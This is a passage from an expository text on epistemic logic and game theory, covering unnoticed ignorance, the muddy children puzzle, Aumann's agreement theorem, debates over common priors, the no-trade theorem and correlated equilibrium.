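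The argument does not require people to be good at logic, so Samet could allow states in which they do not know the tautologies. But two other results do require logical ability. One is positive introspection, which Section 1 derived from truth and negative introspection by replacing an event with an equal event. The same derivation with formulas works only if Ann knows that two formulas are equivalent. In Aumann's states she does, because the equivalence is a tautology, but Samet has to assume positive introspection separately.

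The previous section's matching result, that "Ann knows f" is in a state exactly when f holds throughout her cell, also depends on Ann's knowing every consequence of what she knows. In Samet's states, a proposition can hold throughout Ann's cell without her knowing it, perhaps because she has never worked it out. An analyst who infers Ann's knowledge from her cells would then predict that she knows more than she does.

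It also matters whether the knowledge operator applies to formulas or to events. In *S5 knowledge without partitions*, Samet (2010) constructs operators on events that satisfy all the knowledge axioms but do not come from any partition. According to MaRDI's database review of the paper, this cannot happen if there are finitely many states or if the operator applies to every set of states. So it does not affect examples like the die.

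### Ignorance that goes unnoticed

Negative introspection fails when people do not notice their own ignorance, as in the smoke alarm example. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Common Knowledge* illustrates this failure with the Sherlock Holmes story about the dog that did not bark. Let *a* be the state with a break-in and a barking dog, and *b* the state with no break-in and a quiet dog. Holmes can tell *a* from *b*. At *a*, Watson hears the dog and considers only state *a* possible. At *b*, he does not notice the silence and considers both states possible.

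So at b Watson does not know that there was a break-in, and because he cannot exclude a, he does not know that he does not know it. Step 2 of the argument above therefore fails, and so does symmetry, since a fits b but b does not fit a.

Geanakoplos (2021), in *Game Theory Without Partitions, and Applications to Speculation and Consensus*, a paper written in 1989, gives several other stories with the same structure:

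- Scientists would notice the gamma rays from a decaying ozone layer, but do not notice when there are none.
- A gambler takes in the news that a favourite horse is winning and ignores the news that it is losing.
- Someone who finds a proof of a theorem knows that it is true, but someone who finds no proof does not know that it is false.

The mathematical story seems the least convincing. With only two states, the person finds a proof whenever the theorem is true, so finding none would show that it is false. If a theorem can be true without anyone having found a proof, the model should have a third state, c, for that case. At both b and c, the person's only information is that they have no proof, so the natural cells are {a} and {b, c}. With these cells, the person knows when they do not know that the theorem is true. An apparent failure of negative introspection can thus result from having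 too few states in the model. Watson's case is different because he misses what the silence shows.

Such mistakes can also change what people do. Geanakoplos gives an example with three states, a, b and c, whose probabilities are 2/7, 3/7 and 2/7. A bet wins 1 at b and loses 1 at a and c. The person considers {a, b} possible at a, {b} at b, and {b, c} at c, which satisfies truth and positive introspection. At a, the person bets because b seems more likely than a. They bet at c for the same reason, and at b because they are certain to win. They therefore lose 1/7 on average. With no information, they would have considered all three states possible and declined the bet.

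With negative introspection, the person would reason at a, "If the state were b, I would know it. I don't, so it isn't b." They would bet only at b and gain 3/7 on average. An analyst who assumes a partition therefore predicts a bet only at b, but without that assumption may predict a bet at all three states. Geanakoplos notes that with partitions, extra information never makes a person worse off on average.

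### Probabilities that add up to one

If Ann's probability for x is 0.7, an analyst will predict that her probability for ¬x is 0.3. This prediction also depends on coherence and completeness. Aumann's *Interactive epistemology II* (1999) adds formulas of the form "Ann gives f a probability of at least a" to the formal language, for every fraction a between 0 and 1. Ann's probability for f at a state is the smallest number that is at least as large as every a for which the state contains such a formula.

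Let E be the event that x holds, which is the set of states that contain x, and let F be the set of states that contain ¬x. Coherence means that no state is in both, so the probability of "E or F" is the sum of their probabilities. Completeness means that every state is in one of them, so "E or F" has probability 1.

Without these properties, Ann's probabilities for x and ¬x can add up to anything from 0 to 2. Suppose she gives probability 0.6 to lists containing x but not ¬x, 0.3 to lists containing ¬x but not x, and 0.1 to lists containing neither. Her probabilities for x and ¬x are then 0.6 and 0.3, which add up to 0.9. If the remaining 0.1 goes instead to lists containing both, her probabilities are 0.7 and 0.4, which add up to 1.1.

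Once the language includes probabilities, a list of formulas can be impossible to satisfy even though no contradiction can be derived from it. An example is the infinite list "Ann's probability for x is at least 0.4", "at least 0.49", "at least 0.499" and so on, together with "Ann's probability for x is less than 1/2". Any finite part of this list can hold, because her probability could be just below 1/2, but no number satisfies the whole list. A derivation uses only finitely many formulas, so none can lead from this list to a contradiction. Aumann's 1999 paper on probability therefore defines a list as consistent if all its formulas hold together at some state of some model.

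Aumann had no axioms from which one could derive everything that holds in all models with probabilities. Heifetz and Mongin (2001) supplied them in *Probability Logic for Type Spaces*. They began with axioms from earlier versions of Aumann's notes and showed that these were incomplete. If Ann gives "f and g" a probability of at most 0.2, and "f and not g" a probability of at most 0.3, then she must give f at most 0.5. The earlier axioms don't imply this, because a model with infinitely small probabilities satisfies them and violates the conclusion.

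Heifetz and Mongin add a rule that compares two finite sequences of formulas. Suppose that at every state, as many formulas hold in one sequence as in the other. For example, one sequence could contain "f and g" and "not f and g", and the other only g. If g holds, exactly one formula in the first sequence holds, and if g does not hold, neither does. The probabilities in the two sequences must then have the same total, and the rule lets us transfer bounds from one sequence to the other. With this rule, every individual formula that holds in all models is derivable. No system with finite derivations can handle infinite lists like the one above.

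### The muddy children

All of these properties matter in the muddy children puzzle, which is related to the barbecue puzzle from Section 1. *Introduction and Overview*, the opening chapter of *Reasoning About Knowledge*, states it for any number of children. In the version used here, there are three children. Ann and Bob have mud on their foreheads and Cath does not. Each child sees the other two foreheads but not their own. Their father says, "At least one of you has mud on your forehead", and then repeatedly asks whether any of them knows whether their own forehead is muddy. It is common knowledge that the children can see each other's foreheads, hear their father, reason well, and answer truthfully and at the same time.

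The label 110 denotes the state in which Ann and Bob are muddy and Cath is clean, and the other states are labelled the same way. Completeness ensures that every forehead is muddy or clean, and coherence ensures that none is both, so there are 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 states. Each child's cells are pairs of states that differ only in that child's own forehead. At 110, Ann's cell is {110, 010}, Bob's is {110, 100} and Cath's is {110, 111}.

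**The announcement leaves seven states.** It rules out 000. At 110 no child considered this state possible, but for all Ann knew, Bob did.

A child can answer yes only if one state of their pair has been ruled out. At 100, Ann's pair was {100, 000}, so she would know that she is muddy. The same holds for Bob at 010 and Cath at 001. At the other four states, 110, 101, 011 and 111, everyone answers no, so three noes let the children rule out 100, 010 and 001. *Inferentialist Public Announcement Logic* (2024) treats the noes as a second announcement, whose content is the formula that no child knows whether they are muddy.

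At the second question Ann and Bob answer yes. Ann's pair was {110, 010}, and she has ruled out 010. Bob's pair was {110, 100}, and he has ruled out 100. Cath still cannot tell 110 from 111, so she answers no. At 111 Ann and Bob would also have answered no, so Cath learns from their answers that she is clean.

The same method predicts the answers for any number of muddy children:

| Muddy children | Yes to the first question | Yes to the second question | Yes to the third question |
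|---|---|---|---|
| One | the muddy child | all three | all three |
| Two | nobody | the two muddy children | all three |
| Three | nobody | nobody | all three |

Eight states are enough here, although the canonical model has infinitely many as soon as there are two people. It is common knowledge that each child knows whether the others are muddy and, before the father speaks, does not know whether their own forehead is. Artemov proves that once we also specify who is muddy, then for every formula about the children's knowledge, either the formula or its negation follows from the description. The eight-state model is therefore an exact substitute for the description, but such a model is not always practical, because the number of states doubles with every child. With twenty children there are more than a million states, but the description needs only about 400 statements.

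If the father asks his question without making the announcement, nobody ever learns anything. Every pair still contains both of its states, so all the children answer no at each of the eight states. Because the answers are the same at every state, they do not rule any out.

How the father makes the announcement also matters. If he whispers it to each child separately, Ann cannot rule out that Bob heard nothing. Bob's "no" is then no evidence that she is muddy, because without the father's information he would have said no even if he had seen only clean foreheads. *Introduction and Overview* then supposes that each child has secretly planted a microphone on the others, so everyone knows that everyone has heard the father. This is enough for two muddy children to work out that they are muddy, but not for three, because Ann does not know that Bob knows that Cath has heard.

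The prediction also depends on what the children can see. *A Model for Knowledge* points out that the cells would be different if it were common knowledge that one child is blind. Suppose that child is Ann, so that all seven states left by the announcement form a single cell for her. At 100 she can no longer tell that she is muddy, so the noes to the first question rule out only 010 and 001. At 011 Bob and Cath would each now know that they are muddy, so the noes to the second question rule out 011. Ann is muddy in all four remaining states, 100, 110, 101 and 111, so she answers yes to the third question. Had she been clean, Bob and Cath would have faced the puzzle with only two children and solved it by the second question. Bob and Cath never find out whether they are muddy, because Ann would answer yes in all four states and her answer therefore rules none of them out.

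The prediction in this puzzle depends on negative introspection. To answer no truthfully, a child has to know that they do not know. The children must notice clean foreheads as well as muddy ones. Suppose they noticed mud but not its absence, like Watson, or like the person in one of Geanakoplos's examples who remembers every good report and disregards every bad one. At 010 Bob would not notice that the other two foreheads were clean, so he would consider all seven states possible and answer no. Ann could then conclude nothing from his no at 110. Whatever mud a child sees, they would consider it possible that everyone is muddy, and also that everyone except themselves is. All three would therefore answer no at every state, however often their father asked.

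## Why can people with the same prior not agree to disagree?

The muddy children learn from one another's answers because each answer depends on what the child can see, and people can learn from one another's probabilities in the same way. If Bob tells Ann that his probability for an event is 1/2, she can rule out every state at which he would have named a different number. Aumann's 1976 theorem applies once they can learn nothing more from such statements: *if two people have the same prior, and their posteriors for an event are common knowledge between them, then the posteriors are equal.* The two may have very different information, but they cannot "agree to disagree", which here means having different posteriors that are common knowledge.

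### Why the posteriors must be equal

Suppose it is common knowledge at the true state that Ann's posterior for an event E is *a* and Bob's is *b*. Let P be the prior, and let C be the common-knowledge cell that contains the true state.

1. An event that is common knowledge contains all of C. So Ann's posterior is *a* at every state in C, not only at the true one.
2. C consists of whole cells of Ann's, which do not overlap. In each of these cells, call it A, the definition of a posterior gives P(E ∩ A) = *a* × P(A).
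3. Adding up these equations for all of Ann's cells in C gives P(E ∩ C) = *a* × P(C).
4. C also consists of whole cells of Bob's, so the same steps give P(E ∩ C) = *b* × P(C). Since P(C) is positive, *a* = *b*.

If two fifths of the pupils in every row of a classroom wear glasses, then two fifths of the class wear glasses. If every column also has the same proportion as the others, that proportion must be two fifths too, because the rows and the columns contain the same pupils. Ann's cells correspond to the rows, Bob's to the columns, and C to the whole class. Both posteriors therefore equal the probability of E given C, which is what Ann and Bob would each believe if they knew only what is common knowledge.

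Only step 4 uses the common prior. If the priors differ, each posterior still equals that person's own prior probability of E given C. So if Ann's prior for heads is 0.7, Bob's is 0.4, and neither has any information about the coin, they can tell each other their probabilities repeatedly and neither will have a reason to change.

The posteriors must also be common knowledge, and a few levels of mutual knowledge are not enough. An example from Liang has four equally likely states. Ann's cells are {1, 2} and {3, 4}, Bob's are {1, 2, 3} and {4}, and the event is {1, 4}. At state 2, Ann's posterior is 1/2 and Bob's is 1/3, and each knows the other's. But Bob cannot exclude state 3, where Ann would consider state 4 possible and so would not know his posterior. The common-knowledge cell contains all four states, and Bob's posterior varies within it, so his posterior is not common knowledge.

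McKelvey and Page proved in 1986 that people with a common prior have equal posteriors even if only the average of their posteriors is common knowledge. Geanakoplos gives a short proof using the fact that, within C, each person's posterior for E is either constant or higher on average at states where E obtains than at states where it does not. If the average of everyone's posteriors is common knowledge, it is constant throughout C, so it cannot be higher where E obtains. Therefore no individual posterior can vary within C, and each must equal the probability of E given C.

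Two people can agree on a posterior even when their combined evidence is conclusive. In another of Liang's examples, again with four equally likely states and the event {1, 4}, Ann's cells are {1, 2} and {3, 4} and Bob's are {1, 3} and {2, 4}. Every cell contains one state in the event and one outside it, so both posteriors are 1/2 at every state, and this is common knowledge. But if the true state is 1 and they told each other their cells, they would know that the event obtains.

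Step 3 also relies on Aumann's assumption that there are at most countably many cells, each with positive probability. Financial economists often model a trader's information as a number that can take any value in an interval, which gives uncountably many cells. *Events Concerning Knowledge* (Green, 2010) gives an example in which step 3 then fails. Let the state be a number between 0 and 1, and let X be a set of numbers below 1/2 so irregular that no continuous probability distribution assigns it a probability. Ann cannot tell a number x in X from x + 1/2, but she recognises every other number. Bob recognises every number below 1/2, and otherwise knows only that the number is at least 1/2. The common-knowledge cell for the upper half then consists of all numbers from 1/2 to 1 together with X. This cell has no defined probability, so the equation in step 3 has no meaning.

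Green rules out such cases for individual knowledge by requiring each person's information to come from a well-behaved signal, but this does not seem to be enough for common knowledge. If one axiom is added to standard set theory, Green can prove that commonly known disagreement has probability zero. He conjectures that a different extra axiom would make the theorem false. The problem does not arise in models with finitely many states.

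### Reaching agreement by talking

Posteriors are rarely common knowledge to begin with. In 1982, John Geanakoplos and Herakles Polemarchakis showed that two people with a common prior can get there by taking turns to announce their posteriors. Suppose there are nine equally likely states and the event is {3, 4}. The partitions are:

- Ann: {1, 2, 3}, {4, 5, 6}, {7, 8, 9}
- Bob: {1, 2, 3, 4}, {5, 6, 7, 8}, {9}

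The true state is 1. At the start, overlapping cells link every state to every other, so only what holds at all nine states is common knowledge. Ann speaks first.

| Announcement | States it rules out | States left |
|---|---|---|
| Ann: 1/3 | 7, 8 and 9, where she would have said 0 | 1 to 6 |
| Bob: 1/2 | 5 and 6, where he would have said 0 | 1 to 4 |
| Ann: 1/3 | 4, where she would have said 1 | 1 to 3 |
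| Bob: 1/3 | none | 1 to 3 |

Neither Ann nor Bob learns anything about the state from the first two announcements. Bob already knew that Ann would say 1/3, because she would say so in both of the cells he considers possible for her. Ann already knew that Bob's cell was {1, 2, 3, 4} and that he would say 1/2. But when Ann repeats 1/3, Bob learns that the state is not 4, and he changes his mind. If the state were 4, her cell would be {4, 5, 6}, Bob's 1/2 would have ruled out 5 and 6, and she would have become certain of the event.

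Liang works the same example with both people speaking at the same time. They announce 1/3 and 1/2 in each of the first two rounds, then agree on 1/3 in the third. An observer might well conclude after two rounds that they were stuck.

The exchange must end in agreement if there are finitely many states. After each announcement, the listener keeps only the states in their cell at which the speaker would have said the same thing. This either splits some of the listener's cells or changes nothing. Cells can split only finitely often, so eventually no announcement splits any cell, whatever the state. From then on, both people always know in advance what either will say. The event that a given announcement is made is therefore self-evident, so the posteriors are common knowledge and, by Aumann's theorem, equal. Liang puts the number of steps at fewer than the total number of cells in Ann's and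 Bob's partitions, which is six here.

Before that point, the two people's opinions can follow almost any pattern. In *Rational Dialogues*, Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis (2023) recall their 1982 result that, for any number n, two people can repeat their different opinions n times and then suddenly agree. They also prove that any finite sequence of alternating opinions can start a conversation between two people who share a prior and reason perfectly, unless one announces a probability of 0 or 1 and the other does not agree at once.

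For example, suppose we want Ann to give an event probability 1/4, Bob to reply 3/4, and Ann to change her answer to 3/4. Take three states x, y and z with probabilities 1/4, 1/12 and 2/3, and let the event be {x}. Ann knows only these probabilities, and Bob also knows whether the state is z. At x, Ann says 1/4. Bob has excluded z, so he says 3/4, because x is three times as likely as y. He would have said 0 if the state were z, so Ann now excludes z as well and says 3/4.

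The general proof works backwards by adding states like z. To add an opinion to the start of a conversation, we add states to each of the first speaker's cells until that speaker would announce the desired number in every cell. At each new state, the other person is certain either that the event occurs or that it does not. The first opinion then reveals nothing, and the reply, which is neither 0 nor 1, rules out all the new states.

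A long, stubborn argument is not by itself evidence that the speakers lack a common prior or reason badly. The model predicts where such a conversation ends, but very little about how it gets there or how long it takes.

### How much of the partition does the theorem need?

Watson, who does not notice the dog's silence, has no partition. We can still describe him by his possibility sets, which contain the states he considers possible at each state. The proof above fails for people like him because their possibility sets may overlap, and step 3 would then count some states more than once.

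For example, suppose that a, b and c are equally likely, and that Ann considers {a, b} possible at a and at b, and {b, c} possible at c. She never excludes the true state. Her posterior for the event {b} is 1/2 at every state, so it is common knowledge. Bob has no information, so his posterior is 1/3, which is also common knowledge. They agree to disagree because b is in both of Ann's possibility sets.

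Ann's information lacks positive introspection because at c she considers b possible and excludes a, but at b she would consider a possible. Samet proved in 1990 that truth and positive introspection are enough for Aumann's theorem, provided that knowledge is finitely generated, a condition explained below. The theorem doesn't require negative introspection, so even people who overlook their own ignorance cannot agree to disagree.

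The proof recovers a partition by grouping the states at which a person has the same possibility set. The previous section described a gambler who bets at all three states and loses on average. The gambler considers {a, b} possible at a, {b} at b, and {b, c} at c, so each state is its own group. Suppose the gambler's posterior for some event is *q* at all three states.

1. Start with the smallest possibility set, {b}. The probability of the event given {b} is *q*.
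2. The probability given {a, b} is also *q*. Since b contributes a share of exactly *q*, so must a. The same goes for c in {b, c}.
3. The three groups do not overlap, and the event has probability *q* in each. So it has probability *q* overall, and we can compare this with another person's posterior as in Aumann's proof.

The same method works in general. Truth and positive introspection imply that every possibility set consists of its own group plus the groups of the smaller possibility sets inside it, so we can start with the smallest sets and work upwards.

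This needs a smallest set to start from, and the extra condition, that knowledge is finitely generated, provides one. Knowledge is finitely generated if, at every state, everything the person knows follows from their knowing some finite set of propositions. Someone who learns φ also knows that they know φ, knows that they know that, and so on, but φ generates all of these infinitely many propositions. Samet justifies the condition by arguing that people acquire information through experience, which takes effort, so they can acquire only a finite amount. Someone who had seen the result of every toss in an infinite series would violate the condition, since no finite number of results would give them the others.

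The proof uses two consequences of finite generation. Possibility sets cannot keep shrinking forever, each inside the last. There are also only countably many groups, so we can add up their probabilities. The condition always holds when there are finitely many states.

Samet also explains why people might have positive introspection without negative introspection. Suppose Ann can know only propositions up to a certain complexity, and φ is more complex than that. "Ann does not know φ" is at least as complex as φ, so she cannot know that either, and negative introspection fails. Positive introspection can still hold if knowing that she knows something is no more complex than knowing it.

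In one case, the agreement result does not even need the assumption that whatever people know is true. Positive introspection is enough by itself if the prior gives probability zero to every state at which somebody "knows" something false, and everybody always considers at least one state possible.

### Geanakoplos's ranking

With partitions, the same argument explains why people cannot agree to disagree and why they decline to bet against each other. Without partitions, a person may be unable to agree to disagree and still be easily drawn into a bet. Geanakoplos worked out exactly what each result requires. All of the results assume truth, which he calls being *nondeluded*, and the further conditions are as follows.

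- A person's information is **balanced** if, for every event that is self-evident to them, we can give each of their possibility sets a number, its weight, so that the weights of the sets containing a state add up to 1 if the state is in the event and to 0 if it is not. Weights may be negative.
- It is **positively balanced** if we can do this without negative weights.
- It is **nested** if any two of the person's possibility sets either do not overlap or lie one inside the other.

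A partition satisfies all of these. To balance it, we give weight 1 to each cell inside the event and 0 to the others.

By speculation, Geanakoplos means betting or trading for which people have no reason except their different information. Equilibrium means that each person's plan is the best one by their own lights, given everyone else's plan. The ranking is then:

| Condition on everyone's information, besides truth | What it rules out |
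|---|---|
| Balanced | Different posteriors that are common knowledge |
| Positively balanced | Speculation that is common knowledge |
| Nested, with positive introspection | Any speculation in equilibrium |

Each condition is stricter than the one above it, and none can be weakened. If one person's information violates a condition, we can find probabilities, payoffs and other people with ordinary partitions such that the disagreement or speculation occurs.

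The gambler's information is balanced but not positively balanced, which illustrates the difference between the first two rows. To balance {a, b}, {b} and {b, c} over all three states, we must give {a, b} weight 1, because no other set contains a, and {b, c} weight 1, because no other set contains c. These two sets give state b a total weight of 2, so {b} needs weight −1.

The agreement theorem still holds when one of the weights is negative. If the gambler's posterior for an event is the same in all three sets, we get three equations like those in step 2 of Aumann's proof, and adding the first and third and subtracting the second gives the event's overall probability. But a decision to bet depends on inequalities, and subtracting one inequality from another is not valid. In the previous section's bet, which wins only at b, the gambler's probability-weighted gain is 1/7 over {a, b}, 3/7 over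 {b}, and 1/7 over {b, c}. All three are positive, but the true average is 1/7 − 3/7 + 1/7 = −1/7, so the gambler loses money on average despite being better informed than a second person who has no information and expects to gain 1/7 from taking the other side. Both bet at every state, so it is common knowledge that they are betting.

Positive balance rules this out, but people may still bet when the bet is not common knowledge. Suppose that a, b and c are equally likely, and that a person considers all three states possible at a and c but only {b, c} at b. These sets are nested, and they are positively balanced because the set of all states can have weight 1. The person is offered a bet that loses 2 at a or b and wins 3 at c. At a and c, the three equally likely outcomes add up to −1, so they decline. At b, they consider a loss of 2 and a win of 3 equally likely, so they accept and lose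 2. Someone with no information can safely offer this bet at every state, because the person accepts it only at b. The bet is not common knowledge, since the one offering it does not know whether the other will accept. The person who accepts does not know their own plan either, because at b they consider c possible, where they would decline.

This person lacks positive introspection, and the gambler lacks nestedness. Geanakoplos interprets nestedness as a property of memory. If a person keeps facts in a fixed order, perhaps from the most to the least important, and always remembers them from the top down, sometimes further and sometimes less far, their possibility sets are nested. Someone who remembers good news and forgets bad news has no fixed order. If only the first of two reports is good, they remember only the first, and if only the second is good, they remember only the second. The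 possibility sets in these two cases both include the state where both reports are good, but neither set contains the other.

Watson's sets {a} and {a, b} satisfy every condition in the table. He misses what the silence shows, and yet he will neither agree to disagree nor speculate in equilibrium, so a fairly serious error in handling information can leave all of these predictions standing. (Whether real people bet as the model predicts is a matter for experiments.)

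### Should people have the same prior?

All these results assume a common prior, and economists have argued for decades about whether that assumption is reasonable. Aumann defended it in a 1998 reply to the economist Faruk Gul. His view, as quoted in Lederman's *People with Common Priors Can Agree to Disagree* (2015), was that "differences in probabilities should reflect differences in information only". The argument is that rational people with the same information should have the same beliefs, so if we take away everything that one person has learned and the other has not, both should be left with the same beliefs.

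Morris (1995), in *The Common Prior Assumption in Economic Theory*, asks why economists let utilities differ from one person to the next but are reluctant to let prior probabilities differ. In Leonard Savage's theory of expected utility, the standard account of rational choice under uncertainty, we derive both a person's utilities and their probabilities from that person's choices, and nothing in the theory justifies treating the two differently.

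One reply to Morris is that a difference in priors, unlike a difference in taste, calls for an explanation. If Ann likes tea and Bob likes coffee, neither has made a mistake, but if Ann thinks rain is likely and Bob thinks it unlikely, they disagree about the weather, and it makes sense to ask each of them for evidence. This reply does not show that exactly one prior is rational, which Aumann's argument needs, and Bayes' rule does not supply a prior to start from.

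Gul (1998), in *A Comment on Aumann's Bayesian View*, objects that the common prior assumption may not even be meaningful. He distinguishes two readings of the model. In the first, the states and cells only represent what people believe now, about the facts and about one another. On this reading there was never a time before anyone had information, so it is unclear what it means to say that people had the same beliefs then. In the second, there really was such a time, but Gul considers this reading distinctly non-Bayesian, and it makes the common prior itself problematic.

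*How to Make Sense of the Common Prior Assumption Under Incomplete Information* (Bonanno and Nehring, 1996) answers the objection that the assumption is meaningless without a prior stage by restating it in terms of present beliefs. The restatement uses a converse of the agreement theorem. If it is common knowledge that Ann's probability for rain is 0.7 and Bob's is 0.4, Ann would pay Bob 0.55 for a ticket that is worth 1 if it rains, and Bob would sell it. Both expect to gain, and this is common knowledge. With finitely many states, people's present beliefs fit a common prior exactly when there is no such bet. So the assumption has a definite meaning even if there was never a prior stage, but this gives no reason to think it is true.

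The common prior assumption is also very hard to test. *Approximately Common Priors* (Lipman 1995) shows that for any model in which people have different priors but rule out the same states, and any finite number N, there is another model with a common prior in which people have the same beliefs as in the first about the facts, about one another's beliefs, and so on up to level N. So any disagreement that we could establish by asking finitely many questions of the form "what does Ann think that Bob thinks?" is compatible with a common prior. The difference shows only when we consider all the levels, as we do when posteriors are common knowledge.

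Hanson's *Uncommon Priors Require Origin Disputes* (2006) considers where priors come from. Suppose Ann is more optimistic than Bob about a venture, and both trace this to a gene that Ann happened to inherit and Bob did not. If Ann thinks that inheriting the gene had nothing to do with the venture's prospects, it is hard for her to maintain that her prior is the better guide, because she would have to believe that it is connected with the truth in a way that Bob's is not. Hanson proves that if Bayesians agree closely enough on where their priors came from, those priors cannot differ. This seems a better argument than Aumann's, because it does not assume that information determines belief. But it allows priors to differ when people disagree about their origins, as they may well do.

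The common prior assumption also has a practical defence. The game theorist Ziv Hellman reports the common worry that with different priors "anything is possible", since a modeller who is free to choose each person's prior can explain virtually any behaviour. That is a good reason to be careful with such models, but it doesn't show whether real people share a prior.

Geanakoplos shows that people who handle information badly always behave as if they had partitions and different priors. Watson, for example, behaves just like a perfect reasoner who wrongly believes that the dog might stay quiet during a break-in. Two people who start with the same prior may therefore act as if their priors were different, because of their errors.

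Even if we accept Aumann's argument, it may not be enough for the theorem. Lederman points out that it supports only the claim that rational people do in fact start from the same prior. They may not know what that prior is, let alone have common knowledge of it, and without that Ann cannot work out what Bob's 1/2 rules out.

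## Do people bet and play as the model predicts?

The agreement theorem is about people's opinions, which are harder to observe than their trades, bets and moves in games. To predict these actions, the model needs payoffs as well as partitions, and often each state must also specify what people do.

### Why nobody should accept a purely speculative trade

Milgrom and Stokey (1982), in *Information, Trade and Common Knowledge*, asked whether a grain trader who receives a private report on the crop should use it to speculate. Their answer rests on a theorem. Suppose people have already made every trade that was worth making before any private information arrived. *Then it can never become common knowledge that they all prefer some further trade.*

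Levin gives a short proof for people with a common prior:

1. Suppose that it is common knowledge that Ann and Bob both expect to gain from a trade, and let C be the common-knowledge cell. Ann then expects to gain in every one of her cells in C, and Bob in every one of his.
2. Ann's cells in C do not overlap, so she also gains on average over C. So does Bob.
3. Before either had any information, they could have signed a contract to make this trade if C obtains and to do nothing otherwise. Both would have expected to gain from it, but by assumption they had no such contract left to sign.

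The theorem allows trade for reasons other than private information. A farmer who sells part of the crop in advance in case the price falls is buying insurance, which is worth doing before anyone has private information.

Milgrom and Stokey's own version assumes less than a common prior. Traders may disagree about how likely a good harvest is, as long as they agree on how likely each report would be if the harvest were good and if it were bad. If everyone dislikes risk, this version also rules out trades that would leave everyone exactly as well off as before, because half of such a trade would make everyone better off.

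For this result, a state must specify whatever affects people's wealth and tastes, and what each trader knows at the moment of trading. That includes anything they have inferred from prices and from the other side's willingness to trade, which is easy to overlook. Milgrom and Stokey illustrate this with a bet, presented here as a bet on the harvest. A crop report has a number from 1 to 5, with these probabilities:

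| Report | Good harvest | Bad harvest |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.05 |
| 2 | 0.05 | 0.15 |
| 3 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 4 | 0.15 | 0.05 |
| 5 | 0.05 | 0.20 |

Ann's cells are {1, 2}, {3, 4} and {5}, and Bob's are {1}, {2, 3} and {4, 5}. Bob pays Ann a dollar if the harvest is good, and she pays him a dollar if it is bad. The report is 3.

Ann gives a good harvest probability 2/3, and Bob gives a bad harvest 2/3, so on their own information both want to bet. Ann might go further and ask what she can learn from Bob's acceptance. For all she knows the report is 4, but there Bob would give a bad harvest 5/9 and also accept. She learns nothing and still bets. Only a longer chain of reasoning stops her:

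1. At report 1, Bob gives a bad harvest only 1/5 and refuses. At report 5, Ann gives a good harvest only 1/5 and refuses.
2. When Ann's cell is {1, 2}, Bob will therefore accept only at 2, where a good harvest has probability 1/4. So she refuses. By the same reasoning, Bob refuses when his cell is {4, 5}.
3. When Ann's cell is {3, 4}, Bob will accept only at 3, where the odds are even. She has nothing to gain, and if she dislikes risk at all she refuses. The same goes for Bob at {2, 3}.

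The economist Milton Harris called the result the Groucho Marx theorem, after the comedian's remark that he would never join a club that would have him as a member.

In Milgrom and Stokey's model, news can still move prices without causing any trade. Suppose a ticket that pays a dollar after a good harvest and one that pays a dollar after a bad harvest cost the same before the report, and report 1 is four times as likely with a good harvest as with a bad one. If the report is 1, there is an equilibrium in which the first ticket then costs four times as much as the second and nobody trades. Milgrom and Stokey prove that price changes can always reveal everything the traders collectively know in this way.

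Levin considers this nearly impossible to reconcile with the enormous volume of trade in financial markets, and lists several possible explanations. Some traders may need cash or follow rules of thumb, and others can profit from trading with them. Two rational traders may trade because each suspects the other is not rational. Traders may also have different priors, as in an example by Michael Harrison and David Kreps. An asset pays a dividend of 0 or 1 each period, and a dollar next period is worth 0.75 now. One group of investors thinks each dividend is like a fair coin toss, and the other thinks the dividend will stay as it is forever. After a dividend of 0, holding the asset forever is worth 1.50 to the first group and nothing to the second. But the price is 2.40, because the first group buys in order to sell to the second group for 3 as soon as a dividend of 1 arrives.

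Any of these explanations would account for heavy trading, so the volume of trade cannot tell us which assumption fails.

### Playing a game when everyone is rational

In a Nash equilibrium, each player's strategy is a best reply to the strategies of the others. Game theory's standard prediction is that players will reach one, but it isn't obvious why they should when they cannot see one another's choices. In *Correlated Equilibrium as an Expression of Bayesian Rationality*, Aumann (1987) asked what follows from assuming only that the players share a prior and that it is common knowledge that each does the best they can given their information. A state must now specify what each player does, and the partitions must be fine enough for every player to know their own action.

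Aumann's example is the game of chicken. The first number in each box is Ann's payoff and the second is Bob's:

| | Bob yields | Bob dares |
|---|---|---|
| **Ann yields** | 6, 6 | 2, 7 |
| **Ann dares** | 7, 2 | 0, 0 |

Suppose there are three equally likely states, a, b and c. Ann and Bob both yield at a, only Bob dares at b, and only Ann dares at c. If each player knows only their own action, Ann's cells are {a, b} and {c}, and Bob's are {a, c} and {b}.

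When Ann knows only that the state is a or b, yielding gives her 6 or 2, an average of 4, while daring would give her 7 or 0, an average of 3.5. At c she knows that Bob yields, so daring is best. Bob is in the same position with the roles reversed. Both are therefore rational at every state, so their rationality is common knowledge. On average each gets 5. The game's Nash equilibria give the players 2 and 7, 7 and 2, or 4⅔ each, and no mixture of these gives both players 5.

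This pattern of play is a correlated equilibrium. If a referee draws one of the three states and tells each player only their own action, neither can gain by disobeying as long as the other obeys. Aumann proved that if players share a prior and are rational at every state, the probabilities of their joint actions always form a correlated equilibrium. Since a player knows their own action, the states where they take it form whole cells of their partition. In each of these cells the action does at least as well as any alternative, so it also does at least as well on average across all those cells. Conversely, every correlated equilibrium arises in this way, with the referee's draws as the states.

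In this account, each player takes a definite action rather than choosing at random, and the probabilities describe the other players' uncertainty about that action.

The model's predictions depend heavily on the common prior. Aumann gives a game in which whatever one player wins, the other loses. Each has one safe action and two risky ones. If both play safe, Bob pays Ann 1. If only one plays safe, that player gets 2 from the other. If both take a risk, the loser pays the winner 9, and Ann wins if they pick the same risky action while Bob wins if they pick different ones. With a common prior, rational players both play safe. Without one, Ann and Bob may each believe that they will win the 9 with probability 2/3. Both then take the risk, and each expects to win 3 on average, even though their winnings always add up to zero.

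If we drop the common prior but keep common knowledge of rationality, players can take any action that survives repeated deletion. We first delete every action that is worse than some alternative whatever the others do, then do the same in the game that remains, until no more can be deleted. No action is deleted in chicken, so common knowledge of rationality allows even a crash, in which both players dare.

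In *Cognizance vs. Ignorance in Aumann's Model of Strategic Conflict*, Frahm (2016) disputes Aumann's claim that Bayesian rationality inevitably leads to correlated equilibrium.

### Does a state that lists Ann's action take away her freedom?

At state a, Ann yields. It may seem that she has no choice about it, since the state already includes her action.

Aumann replies that the model takes the view of an outside observer who does not know what the players will do. The observer has to list their possible actions, like the possible numbers on a die, and listing an action doesn't cause anyone to take it. Aumann and Brandenburger (1995) answer in the same way in *Epistemic Conditions for Nash Equilibrium*, saying that players are free to act differently, but that a different action belongs to a different state.

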